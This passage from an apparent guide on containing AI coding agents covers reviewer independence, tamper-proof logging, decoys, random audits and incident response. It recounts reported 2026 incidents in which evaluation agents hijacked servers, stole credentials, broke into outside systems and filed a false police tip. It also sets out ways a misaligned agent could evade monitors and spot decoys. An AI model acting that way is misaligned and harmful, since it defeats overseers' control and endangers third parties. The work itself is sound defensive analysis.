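Ghanem proposes measuring a reviewer's independence by dividing its miss rate on flaws from the model it reviews by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. Suppose the example company's reviewing model misses 10 of 200 flaws written by people, but 62 of 200 that the agent was told to write. The ratio is 31% divided by 5%, or 6.2. A misaligned agent could still make the ratio misleadingly low by withholding the flaws that are hardest to detect, a problem discussed in "Testing whether the containment holds".

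The company can also use the ratio to choose among reviewers. A model from another supplier is likely to do better than a copy of the agent, but Ghanem notes that suppliers train on much of the same public data. A model trained on the agent's outputs may be even closer to a copy. Conventional analysis programs use fixed rules to look for particular kinds of error, so they do not share a language model's learned tendencies. They may be more independent than a far more intelligent reviewer for the faults they cover.

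A reviewer also needs something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model given only the code checks the code against itself. For the failing-test agent, the reviewing model should receive the engineer's original request and the old tests, but not the agent's summary of what it did.

With these precautions, automated checking can be very useful. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. However, a misaligned agent might design flaws to exploit a particular reviewer's blind spots, which the organisers had not done.

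Diversity therefore only partly passes the screening question on copies, and its result on disguise depends on whether at least one reviewer can recognise the harm. The company can test whether its reviewers are independent by investigating every serious flaw that reaches production. If they were independent, another reviewer would usually have caught a flaw that one missed. When investigators keep finding flaws that every model approved and that a person or a fixed-rule tool spots quickly, the models share a blind spot or are protecting one another. Either way, the company should stop counting their approvals as separate checks.

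## Monitoring, decoys and random audits

A reviewer who reads an agent's proposed change does not see the commands the agent ran while writing it. Even if the change is harmless, those commands might include a search for credentials or an attempt to open an unrelated repository. Using NIST's techniques, a company can watch for such behaviour (Analytic Monitoring), set traps for it (Deception) and hide when it will inspect the agent's work closely (Unpredictability). All three can become less effective if the agent knows what the company is watching, which files are traps or when the next inspection will happen.

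### Analytic Monitoring

Ross and colleagues divide Analytic Monitoring into three approaches: looking for signs of trouble and damage, combining evidence from different sources, and studying what an attacker did and left behind. Each needs a record the agent has not altered.

#### Logs outside the agent's reach

Ross and colleagues suggest moving a machine's audit records to offline storage, because an intruder may delete or forge them. With an agent, the recording should also happen outside the session's machine, in the hypervisor, the credential broker and the firewall. Each handles part of what a session does, and the agent controls none of them. They can send their records immediately to a store that allows additions but no changes.

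Chaining the records makes tampering visible. The store gives each record a code, computed with a hash function *H* from the record's text and the code before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(record *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Changing or removing an old record changes every later code. If a separate system saves the latest code every minute, an auditor can recompute the chain and find the break. At five megabytes of records per session, the example company would store 100 gigabytes a day, which is cheap.

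The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the company also has to check that its logs are complete. Every session in the register described under Contextual Awareness should have a log, and every log should belong to a registered session. If 99% of sessions have logs, 200 a day do not. Those 200 are unlikely to be a random sample and will probably include sessions involving new tools, emergency repairs and sub-agents. Each machine can send a harmless test event when it starts, and the company can stop any session whose test event does not arrive.

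#### Baselines built for people

A behavioural baseline describes what is normal for a user or program, so the monitoring system can flag departures. Many of the usual warning signs come from watching employees and mean little when the user is an AI agent.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious in an employee | What it means in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working at 3 a.m. | Most staff are asleep | Nothing, because sessions run around the clock |
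| Opening 2,000 files in ten minutes | Nobody reads that fast | Probably an ordinary search |
| Logging in from a new machine | Someone may have stolen the password | Every session starts on a new machine |
| A sudden change of habits | The person may have a new motive | The task or the model may have changed |
| Behaving unlike colleagues | Colleagues show what is normal for the job | The "colleagues" are sessions of the same model |

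Having no colleagues to compare the model with weakens monitoring the most. If a model has planted hidden flaws since the day the company deployed it, planting flaws is part of its baseline, so comparing it with its own past behavior won't flag this as unusual.

Agents are also harder to characterise than ordinary software. *Agent Security RFI*, a submission on the security of AI agents, points out that an agent can respond differently to the same input, and that its failures may be subtly wrong outputs that look much like legitimate ones. But an agent's commands are still separate actions, and a company that gives each session its own identity can attribute them more precisely than it can attribute much of what employees do. Security Boulevard's *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that agents break every assumption behind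 35 years of corporate security practice, including the assumption that logs record separate actions that investigators can attribute to someone.

The example company would do better with a baseline for each type of task than for each user. Fixing a failing test normally means reading one repository, running tests and editing a few files, at any hour and speed. Trying to read the build system's permission settings is odd for that task, whoever does it. The company can also run the same task a dozen times to see how often the odd action recurs. Neither method would expose an agent that hides a flaw in the file it was supposed to edit.

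#### Why nearly every alert is false

Suppose the example company's monitoring system wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. That produces 100 false alerts a day from 20,000 sessions. Suppose also that one session every 100 days does serious harm, and that the system catches 80% of such sessions. Over 100 days:

- false alerts: 100 × 100 = 10,000
- expected real alerts: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- alerts for each real one: 10,000 ÷ 0.8 = 12,500

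Only about one alert in 12,500 is real. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, staff spend a combined 25 hours a day on alerts, or more than 3,000 hours for every real one. By the time a real alert arrives, staff have seen thousands of false alarms and have good reason to expect that this is another.

| Assumption changed | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 in 12,500 |
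| The system catches every harmful session | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| It wrongly flags 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 10 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Two sessions a day are harmful | 102 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 sessions in 122 are harmful | About 1,400 | 14 in 15 |

Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, because harmful sessions are rare. The estimate of two harmful sessions a day comes from the earlier examples of planted flaws. Bhushan cites the rate of 10 in 122 from the AI Security Institute's July hacking runs, and ordinary coding sessions should be far safer. But a company that does not know how often its agents cause harm cannot know how seriously to take each alert.

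The company can reduce false alerts by adding a second check. Suppose this check dismisses 99% of the false alerts and confirms 80% of the real ones. The company would then get one alert a day, and about one in 157 alerts would be real, but it would catch only 64% of harmful sessions instead of 80%. These figures assume that the two checks' errors are independent. The company can also handle alerts from its most sensitive work separately. If 400 sessions a day involve the training code, the original system produces only two alerts a day from them, and staff can investigate both thoroughly.

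Some alerts deserve immediate attention because honest work should never cause them. UK AISI describes a hacking evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage. The institute's general security monitoring also caught the agents in July. A rule that flags any connection from an unexpected outside service works without a baseline of the agent's behaviour.

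#### Measuring what the monitor misses

The 80% detection rate is the hardest number to obtain. When UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts of cheating as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The test may also overstate the monitor's detection rate, because it includes only cheating that people managed to recognise.

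The detection rate can fall when the model changes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An earlier report, introduced in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to map the ways oversight could degrade. If a new model cut the example company's detection rate from 80% to 50%, the security team would still see about 100 alerts a day, and nothing on its screens would show the drop. The company should measure the rate again for every new model, ideally with outside help (see "Testing whether the containment holds").

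Monitoring passes the screening questions on access and memory because it can watch sessions even when they have valid permissions and leave nothing behind. It passes on speed only if an alert can trigger an automatic response, as discussed in "Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems". Monitoring is weaker if the agent knows the rules, and it catches disguised harm only when the surrounding actions look odd. Watching many copies of the agent can reveal patterns that no single session shows, unless the monitor is also a copy and protects the others.

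Hearing about an incident from someone else is the clearest sign that monitoring has failed. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had linked the incident to its own agents.

### Deception

Deception is more than setting traps. Ross and colleagues describe four approaches, and they differ in how much they depend on the agent's ignorance.

| Approach | Example at the company | What happens if the agent knows |
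|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation: hiding real assets | Encrypting stored weights | It still works if the agent cannot get the key |
| Disinformation: giving false information | A decoy credential | The agent can avoid it |
| Misdirection: leading the attacker to a false target | A fake file store | The agent can avoid it |
| Tainting: putting a hidden marker in something worth stealing | A unique phrase in research notes | The agent can remove the marker if it finds it |

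A decoy credential is a key that looks real but opens nothing. The company leaves it somewhere no task requires the agent to look, such as an old settings file on the session's machine. If anyone tries to use the key, the service it appears to belong to raises an alert. A decoy file triggers an alert when something opens or copies it. Honest work rarely involves using an unfamiliar key, so decoy credentials should produce far fewer false alarms than a behavioural baseline.

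#### What a touched decoy proves

A touched decoy proves that something in the session handled it, but how much this matters depends on the action. A coding agent often searches every file in a folder for an error message, which would open the decoy too. If 2% of sessions did this, the company would get 400 alerts a day from one decoy file. It should record these openings without raising an alert.

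Trying to use the key is much more serious, because it shows the agent was willing to use access nobody had given it. It would probably have tried a real key in the same place. But this does not prove the agent has a hidden long-term aim. It may have been stuck on its task and tried whatever it found, as METR's finding about agents on hard tasks would suggest, or it may have followed instructions that an outsider had hidden in a file. If one session in 5,000 tried the key out of curiosity, the decoy would produce four alerts a day.

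Investigators can read what the agent did just before and after using the key, then rerun the session from a saved state with an approved way to request access. If the agent requests access instead of using the key, it was probably just trying to finish its work in the original session. A cautious misaligned agent might also request access, so the rerun helps explain the incident but doesn't rule out misalignment.

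#### Why an untouched decoy proves less

An untouched decoy is good evidence that an agent is behaving well only if the agent would have believed the decoy was real. The NIST handbook describes decoy credentials and decoy files, so a model may well know about them. Anthropic also accepts that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

Suppose the example company's engineers think there is a 10% chance that their model would steal credentials if it could. Suppose also that such a model, if it suspected nothing, would have a 90% chance of trying a decoy within a month, and that a harmless model would never try one. If a month passes and nobody has touched the decoys, the chance that the model is a thief becomes:

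(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) = 1.1%

The first product is the chance that the model is a thief and left the decoys alone. If suspicion halved a thief's chance of trying a decoy, from 90% to 45%, the same calculation would give 5.8%. If a thief always recognised decoys, the result would stay at 10%, and the engineers would have learned nothing from a month in which no decoy was tried. They cannot find out whether the model suspects decoys by asking it, because a model that hides its aims could also hide its suspicions.

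Suspicion can still help the company, because an agent that fears traps may avoid real credentials too. Ross and colleagues want deception to leave attackers unsure how to proceed. If nine of every ten keys the agent could find were decoys, an agent choosing at random would have a 90% chance of picking a decoy first. However, a company that follows "Restricting the agent's privileges" keeps its real keys in a broker, so an agent that knows this can assume any key it finds is a decoy. The broker is still the better protection because it also works against an agent that knows about it.

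#### The cost of planting falsehoods

Decoys can mislead honest people and agents as well as thieves. Ross and colleagues warn that poorly implemented deception can leave users and administrators unsure how their own systems will behave, which makes suspicious activity harder to detect. An engineer repairing a service at night might try a decoy key, lose half an hour and set off a false alarm that the security team has to investigate. If decoys wasted ten minutes a month for each of the example company's 500 engineers, the company would lose about 83 hours of work a month.

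False research data would be much worse, because an agent could quote an invented result in a report, or the company could train its next model on it. The example company should therefore limit its decoys to keys and files that no task uses, and never plant falsehoods in experiments, documentation or working code. A few people should keep the list of decoys where the agents can't access it. They also have to keep the decoys up to date, because a key for a service the company closed two years ago will not look real.

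Too many decoys could make an agent more reckless. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, Claude treated real systems as part of an exercise. An agent that has learned to expect fake targets might make the same mistake with a real one. Transcripts of agents touching decoys could also teach later models what decoys look like, so the company should keep those transcripts out of training data.

Deception passes the screening question about access, since even an insider with valid permissions has no reason to use a decoy. It also passes the memory question, and the speed question because the alarm is automatic. It fails the knowledge question, and the disguise question because an agent can sabotage its assigned code without touching a decoy. Its result on the copies question depends on whether one session can warn the others. Security staff should trigger each decoy every month to check that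 its alarm works, since a broken alarm and a well-behaved agent both produce no alerts.

### Unpredictability

Ross and colleagues distinguish between changing *when* something happens, such as by asking users to log in again at random intervals, and changing *how* it happens, such as by rotating responsibilities among staff. For a company containing an agent, the random audit is a particularly useful application, in which a person examines everything the agent did in a session, whether or not anything seemed suspicious.

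The company should choose which sessions to audit only after they have finished, using random numbers that no agent can read or influence. The agent can then know the audit rate, the method and even the auditors' names without learning which sessions will be audited. Auditing every fiftieth session would cover as many sessions, but an agent that could count them would know which ones to behave well in. Unlike decoys, random audits therefore still work when the agent knows how they are done.

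Changing the system at random can make monitoring harder, because normal behaviour then varies more. Ross and colleagues list this among the possible conflicts between techniques. Auditing randomly chosen past sessions avoids the problem, because it does not change the agent's environment.

#### What a 2% audit rate can find

If the example company audits 2% of sessions, a single harmful session has a 2% chance of being in the sample. For *n* harmful sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

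1 − 0.98*ⁿ*

Auditors may examine a harmful session without recognising the harm. If they recognise half of the harmful sessions they examine, each harmful session has a 1% chance of being caught, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

| Harmful sessions | Chance that auditors examine at least one | Chance that they recognise at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 35 | 51% | 30% |
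| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 228 | 99% | 90% |

Audits therefore suit harm that an agent repeats, such as weakening one experiment after another. They protect poorly against a single decisive act, such as copying the weights or planting one back door, which would have a 98% chance of not being sampled. If an agent had one harmful session every 100 days, auditors would examine a harmful session about once every 14 years. At two harmful sessions a day, they would examine one about every 25 days, after the agent had planted about 50 flaws.

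The last column also assumes that each harmful session gives the auditors an independent chance to catch the agent. If an agent used the same trick 100 times and the auditors did not understand it, they could examine several of those sessions and miss the harm in all of them. Rotating auditors between teams helps, since someone from another team may know the trick.

Auditing 2% of sessions means 400 audits a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take 133 hours, the work of about 17 full-time people. The company can use that time better by auditing sensitive work more often. With the same 400 audits, it could examine 100 of the 400 daily sessions on the training code and 300 of the other 19,600 sessions. The chance of examining a given harmful session in the training code would rise from 2% to 25%, while the chance elsewhere would fall only to 1.5%.

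#### What clean audits can rule out

Random audits also show what the monitoring system misses, because they include sessions it did not flag. But if auditors examine *N* random sessions and find no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of harmful sessions is below about 3 ÷ *N*. After 90 days at 400 audits a day, *N* is 36,000, so the upper limit is one session in 12,000. At the example company, that would still allow 1.7 harmful sessions a day, even if the auditors recognised every harmful session they saw.

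Random audits pass the screening questions on access, copies and memory. Spreading the harm across many sessions does not help the agent, because any session can be selected for audit. Audits fail on speed because they happen after the act, and they pass on disguise only as far as the auditors can recognise sabotage. It is a bad sign if the audit team reports no problems of any kind, because 400 sessions a day should contain plenty of honest mistakes.

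### Does containment need detection?

These numbers bear on a dispute over how far a company can rely on containment alone. On 3 December, the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security policy, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). Verma observes that AI companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but argues that detection has not kept pace with what models can do, and that "we can't contain or control what we can't see".

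The Institute for Security and Technology had made a fuller case for detection in February. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue that early detection lets people intervene before a loss of control causes serious failures. Their warning scale puts isolated incidents in real use at Level 2, widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm at Level 4, and the fundamental failure of control mechanisms at Level 5, the highest level. A company has to notice incidents to place itself on this scale, so one with poor monitoring could rate itself at Level 2 when it was actually at Level 4.

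The NIST handbook starts from almost the opposite position. Ross and colleagues list eight techniques that do not rely on detection, and they write of the Withstand goal that "detection is not required for this goal to be meaningful and achievable". They say in effect the same about restoring systems after an attack, since a company can keep replacing resources with trustworthy copies whether or not it has found one.

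Verma's claim is too strong if taken literally. On 9 July, OpenAI's firewall blocked a direct connection from an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, and blocking it did not depend on anyone watching.

But those controls can fail, and someone has to notice when they do. Suppose a boundary fails once a year. If the company takes a day to discover the failure, the boundary is open for 0.3% of the year. If discovery takes 91 days, as it did at OpenAI, counting from the first stray file, the boundary is open for a quarter of the year. The handbook lists Adaptive Response, the technique of changing defences as risks change, as ineffective without Analytic Monitoring.

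Verma's argument is strongest for harm done through legitimate access, which permissions, network boundaries and resets do not stop. An organisation under attack may be able to keep working despite damage it has not found, but an AI company that trains a new model with sabotaged code may carry the damage into every later model.

The example company should therefore set its permissions and boundaries as if its monitoring caught nothing, and judge the monitoring first by how quickly it detects a broken boundary. An agent that sabotages its assigned work crosses no boundary, so the company depends on a person or an independent check to detect the bad work.

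## Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems

Detecting harm limits the damage only if someone acts on it. NIST's technique for this is Adaptive Response, which Ross and colleagues divide into three approaches. Dynamic reconfiguration changes how systems are set up without stopping them, for example by cutting one session's network connection. Dynamic resource allocation moves resources between tasks, for example by giving a suspended agent's urgent work to another model. Adaptive management changes how the company uses its defences, for example by requiring approval for an action that used to be automatic.

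During an incident, the company has to take these steps, roughly in this order: decide to stop the agent, suspend its sessions, revoke the sessions' credentials, preserve the evidence, find out what the agent touched, restore clean systems, and decide when to resume.

### Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many numbered ports on other machines to see which respond. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Agents on a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, which may be why the activity seemed acceptable. But agents had created two administrator accounts on the server on the evening of 26 June, and two days after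 the alert they began running their own code on it. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert, by which time the agents' traffic had already brought it down. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI admits that in early July the board's existence and significance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The people who decided to resume work may therefore not have known about the board, which was the most important information for that decision.

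OpenAI now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders therefore no longer need proof of harm before they stop an agent. OpenAI is also building tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, and is deciding in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

The example company could match the size of each stop to the evidence:

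| What stops | Who may order it | Sufficient evidence | Agent work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | An automatic rule or any engineer | One forbidden action | 30 minutes in a half-hour pause |
| All sessions in one repository | Any on-call responder | Harm that may have spread through shared code | About 6 hours in a half-hour pause |
| Every session of one model | Any on-call responder | A broken boundary, or sessions coordinating without permission | About 312 hours in a half-hour pause |
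| The model itself, with its weights locked away | The head of incident response or a named deputy | Signs that the cause is in the weights | 15,000 hours a day until a replacement is running |

One person is enough to order any of these stops, because a needless half-hour pause does far less harm than eight days of delay. Restarting a whole model should require two people, neither of whom is waiting for the agent's work.

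### Automatic stops and false alarms

The events of 19 July show what agents can do while people investigate. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under the new rule, they would have paused the runs at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, provided they had identified which runs to pause by then.

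At a rate of 200 tool calls per 45-minute session, an agent could make another 133 calls in each session before the half-hour deadline, so the company needs some responses that don't wait for a person. In its internal hacking evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

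Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, authorised escalation against an adversary, because an adversary adapts to each measure. The proposal concerns national or global catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful inside a company. Responders rarely know at first which kind of incident they face, so an automatic rule can freeze the session immediately, and people can then decide whether to escalate.

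False alerts disrupt little work if each one pauses only a single session. At the earlier rate of 100 false alerts a day, pausing each flagged session for half an hour would lose 50 hours of agent work a day, or 0.3% of the total. If each alert paused the whole model, the pauses would add up to 50 hours a day, and the agents would hardly ever run. Automatic rules should therefore stop single sessions, and stop the whole model only for a few signals that legitimate work never produces, such as a forbidden connection reaching the outer firewall.

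Stopping an agent at the wrong time can also cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, and stopping an agent that is repairing an outage may prolong the outage. For such tasks, the company should require the agent to work in steps that an engineer can reverse, and name an engineer who can finish the job by hand.

People also learn to ignore real stops when false ones are frequent. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. A misaligned agent could encourage this by triggering stops with harmless actions until engineers loosened the stopping rule. Any change to a stopping rule should therefore need the same review as a change to permissions.

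If a model loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour it flags. To avoid creating this incentive, Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training.

Adaptive Response passes the screening question on access because the company can withdraw permissions it granted. It passes on speed only where the response is automatic, and on copies only if the company can stop every session of a model. It fails on disguise because nobody will respond to harm they mistake for good work.

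### Suspending sessions, revoking credentials and preserving evidence

To suspend a session, the company cuts its network connection, freezes its virtual machine, and saves the memory and disk. Deleting the machine instead would destroy evidence such as half-finished commands. If each machine has 16 gigabytes of memory, saving the memory of all 625 running sessions takes 10 terabytes.

The stop also has to cover anything the sessions started. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers created by models and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A full stop has failed if anything is still running under the model's identity five minutes later.

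Revoking credentials is quick if a broker holds them, because one change at the broker cuts off every session of a model. It is much harder once an agent has copied a signing key, as happened at OpenAI. A server uses this key to mark access tokens as genuine, so the agent can make new tokens as fast as the company cancels old ones. Responders should replace signing keys first, then every secret the agent could have read. Replacing 956 secrets would take about 159 hours if each took ten minutes.

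Some of the stolen credentials may belong to other organisations, which need to know immediately. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

If the logs are already outside the agents' reach, preserving evidence mostly means turning off automatic deletion and copying whatever exists only on the affected machines. OpenAI kept the package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. But evidence can disappear quickly. According to OpenAI's timeline, several agent-created containers and disks were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

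Responders should also discuss the incident on a channel that no agent can read. By 12 July, OpenAI's agents had working tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, so the agents might have been able to read any discussion there of how to remove them.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

Investigators must look back to when the harm began, which may be long before the first alert. Several of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months.

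| Incident | Agents acted | Developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| The earliest of three break-ins by Claude models in hacking tests | April | Late July | About three months |
| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | About seven months |

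The false tip is an example of submitting sensitive forms on real websites, one of the four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's October report on unintended model actions. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, and Claude invented an eyewitness account and submitted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip but told the police nine days later, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The tip had gone to a spam folder, so it never reached detectives.

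Late discovery also gives an agent time to repeat itself. According to Novaknown, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August, while the false tip was still undiscovered.

A company cannot count on the victims of its agent's break-ins to notice them. After the first three Claude break-ins came to light, Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had previously detected the activity.

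### Reviewing 160,000 sessions

If an intruder compromises one machine, or one agent session follows an outsider's hidden instructions, investigators can start with that machine or session and whatever it contacted. But if the company distrusts the model itself, it has to distrust every session that model ran. The example company would run 160,000 sessions in eight days, the time between OpenAI's June alert and its decision to take the server offline. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 53,333 hours, or more than 13 working days for all 500 engineers. If the model had been in use for 90 days, there would be 1.8 million sessions.

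Provenance records reduce the number of sessions to review by showing which ones left something still in use, such as merged code, a stored result or a memory entry. Suppose half of them did. The company can then rank those sessions by how much harm their work could do, starting with the repositories for training, safety evaluation, the build system and agent supervision. If each of these four repositories receives an average share of sessions, together they would account for 12,800 of the 160,000, and 6,400 of those would have left something in use.

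| Sessions | Number | First step | People then read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left work in the four sensitive repositories | 6,400 | None | All 6,400 | 2,133 |
| Left work elsewhere | 73,600 | Fixed rules and another supplier's model flag 2% | 1,472 | 491 |
| Left nothing still in use | 80,000 | A log search for outside connections and misused credentials flags 0.5% | 400 | 133 |
| Total | 160,000 | | 8,272 | 2,757 |

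Fifty reviewers could finish in about seven working days. They still need to search the third group, because an agent can steal data without leaving any work behind. They also have to trace the records forward from each suspect session, since a healthy model may have copied its code or followed instructions in its comments.

Anthropic used a similar two-stage search on a far larger scale, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first pass checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known break-ins and no others as serious. Using Claude makes sense for finding behaviour that a model did not try to hide, but a company that distrusts a model should use a different one for the second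 stage.

Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in because the AI agent it relied on left out some transcripts of sessions with internet access. Even a thorough review can fail if the company's list of sessions is wrong. Reviewing the riskiest sessions first can also delay findings. Anthropic started with hacking tests and reached lower-risk tests last, which helps explain why the false tip took so long to find.

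The company should therefore also read a random sample of the sessions that no person would otherwise see. Reading 1,000 of them would take another 333 hours. Even if all 1,000 were harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as three in 1,000, or about 455 of the 151,728 unread sessions.

For the most sensitive code, discarding the agent's work may be better than reviewing it. The company could return the four repositories to their state before the suspect period and have a trusted model redo the tasks, which would remove flaws that reviewers might miss. Repeating 6,400 sessions would take 4,800 hours of agent time, about a third of a normal day's total. People would still have to review the new changes, and the old ones become harder to undo as other code comes to depend on them.

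Developers sometimes do this with models as well as code. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It then changed the training environments to stop the model from learning the habit again.

### Restoring from backups the agent cannot reach

Cleaning a compromised machine removes only what responders have found, so rebuilding it is safer. On 20 July, OpenAI began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding requires a trustworthy copy of the data. Protected backup, the part of NIST's Redundancy technique that covers recovery, is meant to provide that copy.

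In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, discovered that its backups had no such protection. Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes. According to the founder, it deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his explanation that the agent had found a token with broad permissions, and that the cloud provider, Railway, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and deleted both without asking for confirmation.

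Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database (2026) credits Railway with eventually resolving the incident, which suggests that another copy of the database survived where the token could not reach it. Nothing suggests that the agent meant harm, but a misaligned agent with the same token could have deleted the database deliberately.

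The example company's backup system should run on a network that agents cannot contact and use its own credentials to collect copies. The storage should block everyone, including administrators, from deleting or changing a copy until a fixed period has passed. Hourly copies would limit the loss from a deletion to the work of about 833 sessions, compared with 20,000 for daily copies.

Backups have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover an incident. If the example company kept backups for 30 days, an incident that took 91 days to discover, as OpenAI's did, would leave it with no copy from before the incident. The company could keep hourly copies for a week, daily copies for a month and weekly copies for a year.

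An untested backup may be incomplete or need a key that nobody can find. Each week, an engineer should restore one repository on an isolated machine and compare its hashes with the stored ones. If each test takes half an hour, testing all 50 repositories takes 25 hours of work, spread over just under a year. The same engineer should also try to delete a copy from the backup storage, and raise an alarm if the deletion succeeds.

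Protected backups pass every screening question except the one about disguise. An agent cannot delete them, even if it knows exactly how they work and many copies of it try. But if the agent has hidden sabotage in the code, a backup of that code will contain the sabotage too.

### Working without the agent

A company that cannot work without its agents will be reluctant to stop them. Its responders will then feel pressure to find an innocent explanation for every alert. At the example company, agents do 15,000 hours of work a day, while 500 engineers working eight hours each can do 4,000. The engineers cannot take over all of the agents' work, so the company has to decide in advance which work must continue when the agents are stopped.

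Suppose the four essential functions need 2,000 of the 20,000 daily sessions, or 1,500 hours of agent work. There are three ways to cover it:

- **An older model** already fits the company's tools and is ready within minutes. But it may share training data, and therefore aims, with the model under suspicion.
- **Another supplier's model** has different weights, though it may make some of the same mistakes. It would also see the company's source code, so lawyers and security staff have to agree terms beforehand. The company should test it on real tasks every month, because nobody wants to discover during an incident that it cannot use the build system.
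- **People** are the only option if the company distrusts all its models. An engineer who used to take an hour over a task may need three after a year of leaving it to an agent, and at that rate the essential work alone would exceed what all 500 engineers could do.

The company could use an older model for customer service systems and another supplier's model for urgent code repairs, while people supervise and make release decisions. At least two employees should be able to run each essential system by hand. If 20 engineers practiced this for one day every three months, it would take 640 hours a year. If a drill stalls because only the agent can deploy a service, the company can fix that dependence before an emergency.

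### Deciding when to resume

The company should restore service only after it has removed the cause of the incident. Gruetzemacher argues that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat recreates the original conditions. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example, because despite the repairs the agents still had a similar server, similar tasks and the same tendency to look for a way out.

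Before restarting the agent, the example company should be able to state how the incident began, which systems and credentials it affected, and what has changed since. If the fault was in one machine or one set of instructions, a rebuilt machine may be enough. If the fault is in the model's weights, the company has to retrain or replace the model, because leaving it idle for a week does not change the weights. If investigators cannot tell where the fault was, they should assume it is in the weights.

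The restart can also be gradual. After the July break-in, OpenAI decided to reapprove models for one type of work at a time, with restrictions on each, and did not automatically reopen even its lower-risk hacking evaluations. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then restarted most of them but kept some closed until people could inspect them.

The example company might begin with 200 sessions a day in repositories that hold nothing sensitive. Reading every session would take 67 person-hours a day, which the company could sustain for a week but not for long. If the readers find no problems, the company can add ordinary repositories next and the training code last. It should write down beforehand what would halt the restart, because engineers with a week of delayed work will otherwise be tempted to explain away the first bad sign.

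## Counting the productivity cost and choosing a set of controls

Many of the controls described so far would each reduce the example company's agent work by less than 1%, but together they would reduce it by much more. Lost engineer time also matters more than lost agent time. The company can run another agent while one waits for a package, but an engineer who stops to approve a command loses that time and often loses track of their own work too.

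### Six kinds of cost

| Kind of cost | Techniques that mainly cause it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Privilege Restriction, Substantiated Integrity, Analytic Monitoring, Unpredictability | Random audits take 133 hours a day |
| Waiting | Segmentation, Non-Persistence, Contextual Awareness, Adaptive Response | Missing packages delay agents by 125 hours a day |
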